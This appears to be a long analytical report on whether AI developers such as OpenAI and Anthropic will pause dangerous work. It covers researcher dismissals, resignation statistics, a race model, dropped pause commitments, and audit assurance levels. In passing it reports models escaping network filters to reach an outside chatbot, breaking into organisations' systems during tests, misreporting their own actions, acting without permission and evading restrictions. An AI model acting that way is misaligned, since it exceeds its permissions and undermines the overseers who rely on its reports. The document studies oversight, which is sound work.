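OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. It also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. In the same week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed its own safety tests, so launches did not always take priority. But the answer doesn't address Robinson's two first-hand claims, and both are easy to check. Personnel files would show whether anyone on the safety teams came from aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI could also list how many days passed between the last test result and the release for each of the 12 launches. If the gap was regularly several weeks, Robinson's account would be in doubt.

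### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which appeared in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

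On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident from outside, and wanted to know what staff had told him. They called in Wang, Korbak and Balesni, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed Wang, Korbak and Balesni in simultaneous meetings. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

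Korbak and Balesni both had reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation. Balesni had been campaigning inside OpenAI for an agreement among developers not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and he says the company had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

The three say they heard different reasons. The table combines their accounts with what OpenAI told the Journal and NPR. NPR's report appears on KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

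| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked secrets | The mishandling of information by the three went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way | Signal was not an approved channel, but using it was not the only reason |
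| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem |

Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to its recruiting inbox and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI has firmly defended its decision to fire three safety researchers but has given only vague reasons for it. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing any details.

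The researchers can testify to the phone checks, what managers told them and the lack of any written explanation. They can only infer that the reasons were pretexts, because that depends on what other people were thinking. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. He later said part of him wished it had been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people. There are therefore at least three possible explanations: a real breach, a pretext and an honest mistake. The first two could both be true if somebody broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee.

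The public evidence does little to distinguish the three cases. Whichever is true, the researchers would deny leaking and a company worried about lawsuits would say little. The deleted messages might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's comment on Wang is slight evidence that the case against her was weak, because she says the company gave her a reason that its spokeswoman then described as unproblematic. But OpenAI may object to something it hasn't disclosed.

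The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end outside oversight, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. The agreements count against the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of the assessors, although backing out would have been awkward after so much publicity.

Several records could move the argument further:

- Wang's requests to the IT department. If her account is accurate, they should exist and have dates, so their absence would count heavily against her. Finding them would support what she says about the access but would not reveal why OpenAI dismissed her.
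- The policies in force when Korbak and Balesni contacted Greenblatt. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules while the Hugging Face investigation was going on.
- OpenAI's treatment of other staff who used Signal for work. If many did and only three safety researchers lost their jobs, the case for a pretext would be much stronger.
- The kind of information involved. Achiam, who had left OpenAI by then, accepted that safety researchers cannot disclose technical secrets freely, but thought the public needed to know what sort of information could justify so drastic a step.

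A clearer rule might have made the dispute easier to resolve. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model designs. An employee can still break that rule, but everyone can tell what it prohibits.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance. But a dismissal can frighten staff whatever its motive, so an assessor who hears no complaints from OpenAI staff this winter should be slower to conclude that they have none.

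### Contracts and leaks in 2024

OpenAI had faced similar complaints two years earlier. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising it. Anyone who refused could lose equity (a financial stake in the company) that they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken such equity back. The company then released most former employees from the ban. Mowshowitz covered the aftermath in *OpenAI #8*. The agreements had also forbidden people to mention that they existed, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees said nothing critical because they were content or because they had signed.

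In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half of the signers withheld their names. Anonymity protects witnesses but prevents readers from judging what those witnesses could have seen. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the whistleblowers for alleging recklessness while giving few details. They may have been bound by confidentiality agreements or had nothing specific to report.

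Leopold Aschenbrenner's case most closely resembles the 2026 dismissals. Fortune (2024) reported in July that after a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

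OpenAI has at least twice dismissed internal critics over contacts with outside researchers. These cases suggest that the company singles out critics if it rarely dismisses anyone for leaking. If such dismissals are common, the pattern may appear only because journalists write about the critics and not about other employees dismissed for leaking.

### How much ten resignations prove

In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Gizmodo lists a series of safety leaders who left between May 2024 and July 2026. We can't tell whether these figures are as bad as they sound without knowing how many people leave a well-run developer, and the reasons for the departures are harder to establish than their number.

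In a hypothetical company with 100 safety staff, ten resign in a year. This example assumes that each person decides independently, and it uses three invented pairs of leaving rates for healthy and unhealthy companies. A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence that the company is unhealthy.

| Leave a healthy company | Leave an unhealthy company | Chance of ten if healthy | Chance of ten if unhealthy | Likelihood ratio |
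|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.7% | 13.2% | about 8 |
| 8% | 10% | 10.2% | 13.2% | about 1.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 13.2% | 0.3% | about 1/39 |

Someone who began at even odds would put the chance that the company is unhealthy at 89 per cent in the first case, 56 per cent in the second and under 3 per cent in the third. The third figure is so low because an unhealthy company would have lost about twenty people in that case. The same ten resignations can therefore be evidence that the company is unhealthy, almost no evidence either way, or evidence that it is healthy.

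Departure rates also depend on whom a company hires. A developer that recruits people who worry about AI may lose more of them in protest than one that doesn't, even if it is more careful. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, yet the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off the wave of autumn 2026.

The assumption of independence fails here as well. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names four people who left after Coxon and before Robinson, three from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. If Coxon's example encouraged some of the others to leave, the six departures are weaker evidence than six independent judgements would be. Because the six people came from three companies, their departures are also better evidence about the industry than about OpenAI.

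Outsiders mostly hear about the people who leave and then speak. Two companies might each lose twenty people over safety. Ten say so publicly at the first company, but only one does at the second, because the others could lose their equity by speaking. An outsider who counts the protests concludes that the second company is safer, when the counts differ because of the contracts. The count also leaves out employees who are content.

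Some readers of Robinson's essay proposed that everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. The information would be useful, though it could raise or lower a critic's credibility. Criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, because they would lose money if it damaged the company. Someone who has sold their shares doesn't risk that loss, which makes it easier to be frank but also easier to be careless.

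Testimony from people who stay avoids part of this problem. In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, so those who quit are not the only ones worried. But the letter was about the pace of the whole industry, and their signatures are not evidence of what happens to an alarm at a particular company.

### Asking everyone the same questions

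An anonymous survey can reach both satisfied employees and frightened ones. It works best when it asks about events, such as whether the respondent raised a safety concern in the past three months, who answered it, and what changed. Questions about attitudes, such as "Do you feel that safety is a priority here?", encourage staff to repeat the company's slogans.

The response rate matters more than the headline result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees answer, and 60 of them report that a manager overrode a safety concern without giving a reason. That is 20 per cent of those who answered, but the share among all staff could be from 6 to 76 per cent, depending on what the other 700 would have said. If 900 answer and 180 report the same thing, the range narrows to between 18 and 28 per cent.

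An outside body should hold the raw survey answers and publish the questions, because a company that runs its own survey can recheck only the more worrying answers, as Anthropic did in its February survey on automated research. That body should also combine the results of small teams, since a manager with four researchers can easily guess who complained.

Reporting channels can carry urgent warnings, for which a survey every six months is too slow. The 2024 open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked for an anonymous process through which staff could reach a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. American pilots have had a similar channel since 1976. They can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which, unlike the aviation regulator, cannot fine them. They send in many thousands of reports a year, which is good evidence that they trust the system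 but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Such reports can also supply data for risk estimates, as the Australian anaesthetists' reports did.

A developer could copy the practice of separating the people who receive reports from those who can punish the sender, but anonymity would be harder to provide. Many pilots can make the same mistake, but only a handful of people may know about a particular unreleased model, and the details that make a warning useful may identify who sent it. Whistleblower laws can protect someone who has been identified, but they cannot restore that person's anonymity.

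Exit interviews would help most with the problem of resignations if an outside body asked everyone who left the same questions, including those who left for better pay or a shorter commute. The interviewer would ask why they were leaving, whether they had ever raised a safety concern and what happened as a result, and whether any agreement limited what they could say. People who hope to return or need a reference may still be guarded, and exit interviews miss everyone who stays. The private interviews with current staff that METR has proposed would partly fill that gap. After a few years of such interviews at several developers, an assessor could replace the invented leaving rates in the table with real ones.

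## Whether a developer will stop when it should

Testimony and technical records show what a company has done. To predict whether it will halt a dangerous project, an assessor also needs to know what the company would lose by stopping and who inside it could order a stop. The assessor can use game theory to study the losses by treating each company as a single competitor in a race.

### A race between two developers

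Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. They make five main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
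- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, runs from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

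Suppose two developers, with µ = 1 and e = 1, don't know their own capability or each other's. Both start at the same safety level, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, d, its chance of winning rises by d. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by d × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by d, which lowers its expected payoff by d × ½. Each developer therefore benefits from cutting safety as long as s is above ½. Both end up at ½, where the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

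With n teams, the safety level in this case is µ/(en), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The chances of disaster for two developers with µ = 1 are as follows.

| What the developers know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
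| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. The race is safest when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A developer that knows it is weak will take more risk to catch up, and one that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When both capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e. A leader at 0.8 with a rival at 0.5 has a lead of 0.3, so at full enmity (e = 1) it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. At half enmity (e = 0.5) it chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

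This result is about knowledge of capabilities, not of precautions, so it is no argument against making developers publish their safety measures.

The model leaves out staff who might resign, a board that might overrule the chief executive, and regulators. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone equally, so the company that causes one loses no more customers than its rivals do. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposed adding a regulator, and another comment pointed out that developers may need some safety just to make a working product.

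Such additions could change the answer a great deal. Suppose that in the first example each developer also faces a penalty for cutting safety, whoever wins. The penalty is 0.25 for abandoning safety and proportionally less for smaller cuts. The loss from a cut of d is now d × ¾, so both developers stop at a safety level of ¾ and the risk of disaster halves to 25 per cent. The model cannot show whether real developers face penalties of that size, from courts or from their own employees.

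### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The requirement did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic replaced its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains recommendations for keeping risk low across the industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

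- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

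That leaves out the case people worry about most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Its policy resembles the race model's result for known capabilities, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

Anthropic's main reason, which also drives the model, is that if one developer stopped and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this has not happened yet. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers.

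Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promise worthless. The charge that Anthropic broke its commitments is partly unfair, because nobody has shown that it kept training a model when the old policy required a pause. But outsiders get little protection from a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes difficult to keep. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is also mild evidence of candour, because a company that never meant to pause could have kept the promise, and the good reputation it brought, until a pause was required.

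If the lack of regulation were the main obstacle, one would expect Anthropic to lobby for strong government powers to stop developers. Wiblin describes a federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. It would let the government halt training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced one court that the danger was imminent, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration more discretion, but points out that the bill could have let state attorneys general go to the court as well.

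On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and that the organisers cited the February decision. The statement also accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Such behaviour is consistent with the race model, in which a developer that fears a rival's success will cut its own safety even though it understands the danger. The signatures show how many people distrust the company, but they don't show what it would do in a crisis.

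In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, while Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, Anthropic had found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic carried on even though it had once promised to pause and had higher safety-culture scores than OpenAI. This was a small test of whether developers will stop when they should, and the two companies' situations differed because OpenAI had just had the worse incident.

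### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced three stops between August and October 2026. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training that rewards a model for good results. Astra was OpenAI's next family of models.

| When | Trigger | What stopped | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Delays to research, and monitoring that uses extra computing power |
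| 20 September to 1 October | A research model got limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days of training |
| Announced 28 September | Tests found more deception and more unauthorised action | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A flagship launch |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August pause. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause ended. It wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for this.

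The September event that triggered the pause was minor in itself. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the network's filters and used it to query an outside chatbot. OpenAI spent the pause using its own agents to attack the research network. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacks exposed weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet.

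OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual conference for software developers. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI still had new models on the market. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that it added two more models the week before the announcement, when training was already paused.

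OpenAI has not named the people who ordered any of these stops. Under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide after receiving advice from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. Nobody outside the company knows whether the August and September decisions followed this process.

### Three explanations for the pauses

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis using three models of government. He treated each government first as a single rational actor that picks the best means to its ends, then as a set of organisations that follow routines, and finally as a group of officials who bargain with one another. Some facts make sense under one model but not another. Soviet crews didn't camouflage their missile sites in Cuba, which is hard to explain as the choice of a government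 that wanted secrecy, but makes sense if the crews were building the sites as they always did at home.

If OpenAI is a single rational actor, it paused because it expected stopping to do it less harm than another break-in. Senators and state attorneys general were investigating the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman had agreed, so a pause in September looked less likely to hand the lead to a rival. Altman had also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*, which removed one reason to look unstoppable. The shortage of computing power may also have made pausing easier. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting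 new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that much demand gives up less by pausing a training run, because it can use the freed computing power to serve customers, although OpenAI used a good deal of computing power to attack its own network.

If this account is right, somebody compared the options in writing before each pause, and OpenAI will pause for longer when its rivals slow down too. No such comparison is public, and neither is the financial cost of the pauses. The account also doesn't easily explain why nobody paused one hacking test in June and early July, when OpenAI would have lost little by doing so. And it is too easy to apply after the fact, because one can find some benefit to OpenAI in almost anything it does.

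Routines explain the August events better. Once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on Astra the same day. Projects then resumed one at a time as each met the new security standard, which is how an organisation behaves when it is working through a checklist.

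Routines also explain why stopping the model in September took so long. A monitor flagged the internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown staff expected did not happen and they were confused about what to do. If this alert was in the highest class, staff took about five times as long as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule allowed.

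If routines drove the pauses, there should be dated tickets, restart conditions written before the restart, and the same response to the same kind of alarm whether or not a launch is near. OpenAI has published none of these. Most of all, an assessor would want a count of the serious alerts that did not lead to a pause. However, no published rule seems to have required OpenAI to stop training all its most capable models because one of them had reached a chatbot, so somebody must have decided to go further than the rules.

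Bargaining within OpenAI could explain its decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the decision followed from concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing it from giving up too easily, and safety and product staff would probably weigh these differently. Wiblin argues that AI companies fear their employees will conclude they are the bad guys, because they would then struggle to keep and hire the people they need. That gives safety researchers some power even without formal authority. Staff had already resigned over safety, and at a company meeting earlier in September, Altman had discussed a pause coordinated with other developers.

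If this account is right, there should be earlier drafts of the decision that give different dates, objections from the teams that lost a launch, and exemptions for projects with powerful sponsors. People's positions on the decision should mostly match their jobs. The missing evidence is the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the names of those who opposed it, and any record of leaders overruling someone.

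The last two accounts would be easiest to distinguish in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the "bar" was a score that OpenAI had fixed before the tests, a routine stopped the release. If people argued afterwards about whether the results were good enough, bargaining stopped it, and the next such argument could end in a release.

### When formal authority failed

OpenAI's history shows why an assessor should look beyond the organisation chart. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had full legal power to do this, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman was back five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

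A month later, OpenAI announced a safety framework that let the board veto decisions to develop or release models, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). In practice, though, a board that could not make a dismissal last might also struggle to enforce a halt that the staff opposed.

Employees do not always use their leverage to favour speed. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used it to bring back the chief executive, but by autumn 2026 many of them wanted the company to slow down. A board that ordered a halt then would probably have had more support from staff. The race model leaves employees out, although at OpenAI they may have mattered more than the directors.

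### Pausing before the damage

A pause after a public disaster is weak evidence that a company would have paused before one. Suppose, with invented figures, that every company that would stop in time also pauses after a disaster, but so do 80 per cent of those that would not. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which raises a 50 per cent probability that a company would stop in time to only 56 per cent. Halting a project because of an internal warning, when no outsider knows of a problem, is much stronger evidence. If 30 per cent of the companies that would stop in time have done that, and 5 per cent of the others, the ratio is 6 and the probability rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

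The two-week pause in August is mostly weak evidence that OpenAI will stop when it should. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are somewhat better evidence, because in both cases OpenAI acted on something much smaller than a break-in. But Congress and the press were watching closely by then, and a company under that scrutiny may stop for things it would otherwise let pass.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is an earlier, less well-known pause. On 20 July, a day before its first public statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had cut off its staff's access to an experimental model built for long tasks. The model kept looking for ways round its restrictions, and once posted on the public website GitHub although it had been instructed to use only Slack, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking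 Free?*. OpenAI fixed the gaps and restored limited access. As far as outsiders know, no public pressure prompted the pause.

Yet that same summer OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue after an alarm and restarted them after a break-in. The company evidently could stop a model its employees were using for everyday work, but it did not stop one it was testing. Whether OpenAI stops in time may therefore depend on the activity, and an assessor would do better to consider training, testing, staff use and release separately.

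OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI says a central control can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This would have helped in September. A quick, reversible stop is less disruptive, so people should be more willing to use it. But OpenAI has not said who may give the order, and it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions.

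OpenAI could publish every top-priority alert since 1 October, with the time staff took to stop the activity and any launch due that week. If staff were no slower to stop activity just before a launch than at other times, that would be better evidence that OpenAI will stop when it should than the three pauses it has announced.

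## Audits and disclosure laws

OpenAI has no general duty to publish its alerts or how quickly staff acted on them. Outsiders could learn from these records if an auditor read them in confidence and reported a conclusion, or if a law required the company to disclose them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits of whole companies, describes what an auditor would need. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI employee who regretted promoting "iterative deployment". Several co-authors work at organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits.

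### Why the proposal covers the organisation

The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

The auditor would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company used its chips can reveal an undeclared training run. Knowing who wrote a document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it. In the invented case of the ticket left for Thursday's batch, an auditor who tested only the monitor would have passed it because the alarm worked. The fault would have shown up only in the ticket's history.

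### The four assurance levels

An assurance level indicates how much access an audit had and therefore how far readers can rely on its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor may conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some with safeguards off; an organisation chart, written statements and interviews with key staff | There were no glaring problems in the system under review | Whether practice matches the documents, what other systems exist, and anything the company conceals |
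| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; a partial view of models' internal workings; unredacted safety cases, escalation logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | The company followed its procedures in the cases sampled | Areas outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, power to examine any decision, and continuous access to internal messages about safety | There was no large undeclared training run, and earlier findings still hold | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
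| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and physical checks on chips | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The grade measures confidence in the audit's findings, not the quality of the company, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer is dangerous. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and negligence, but they mostly assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Audits at the upper two levels are meant to catch deception.

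For organisational risk, moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably brings the largest gain. At AAL-2 the auditor reads the escalation logs and asks staff how they make decisions in practice, so the ticket would be part of the evidence.

The proposal very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

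Auditors would also state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and return after a serious incident. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would count the refusal against it. Penalising a refusal is fairer than marking a company down for not publishing something, because the company could have met the auditors' specific request in confidence.

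### Where the exercises of 2026 fit

The proposal lists METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's review of the February 2026 report on automated research belongs at the same level. That review took about seven weeks, covered one argument and relied heavily on Anthropic's own answers.

METR's assessment of four developers was broader but still closest to AAL-1. David Rein's attacks on Anthropic's monitors were the kind of targeted testing expected at AAL-2, but METR did no comparable testing at the other three companies and accepted some important statements without verifying them.

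The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is harder to grade. The investigators had raw transcripts, which are better evidence than AAL-1 requires, but the decisions of OpenAI's staff were out of scope. The findings about the agents might therefore meet AAL-1, but the investigation shouldn't be graded as an audit of the organisation.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. Their work came closest to AAL-2, although they studied a single question. That grade depends on what the auditors saw, so Anthropic's redactions for readers don't lower it.

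### Independence, capacity and liability

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting. It was partly checking work it had helped to design, and it risked losing this income if it upset Enron.

Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm with five equal clients gets 20 per cent from each, so an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would have trouble staying under that limit. Insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose between these but calls for progress by the end of 2026. Even with other funding, auditors would need the company's cooperation, as METR does.

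Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies own shares in them, so excluding all shareholders might leave too few auditors. The proposal would instead bar only lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit and would require other team members to disclose theirs.

The specialised organisations that test frontier AI for safety probably employ only a few hundred people full time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff when the proposal came out, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A sudden legal requirement for audits could therefore produce a rush of poor ones. The proposal includes accrediting auditors, training academics to help them, and creating a body to inspect their work, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Inspectors could give a second auditor the same access and compare the two auditors' conclusions.

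Auditors are also much poorer than the companies they would examine. A developer could sue over a report that lowered its share price, and auditors might refuse to audit the riskiest systems because of that threat. The proposal would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised standards. It warns against broader immunity, which could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

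There are also no agreed, detailed criteria yet for a good result, so an auditor may confirm that a company followed a weak policy perfectly.

### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit department checks a company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one would work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it.

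Internal auditors can work inside the company's security systems, so they can examine sensitive material without sending it elsewhere. They also stay long enough to see whether managers fix a problem. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information they would need:

- organisation charts and policies, which show what the company intends
- procedures and system documents, which show how its controls are supposed to work
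- interviews and incident records, which show what staff do
- technical records, such as logs and model weights, which show whether safeguards function

Auditors who see only governance documents can judge the design of a control but not whether it works. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An audit of those documents alone could have been favourable.

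Internal auditors are also easier to capture, meaning they may come to serve the people they check. Someone who moves from a safety team into audit may have to judge controls they recently designed. An outside firm hired to do internal audits may hope to sell the company other services. Reporting to the board achieves little if the board is weak, as OpenAI's was in 2023 when staff forced it to reinstate its chief executive.

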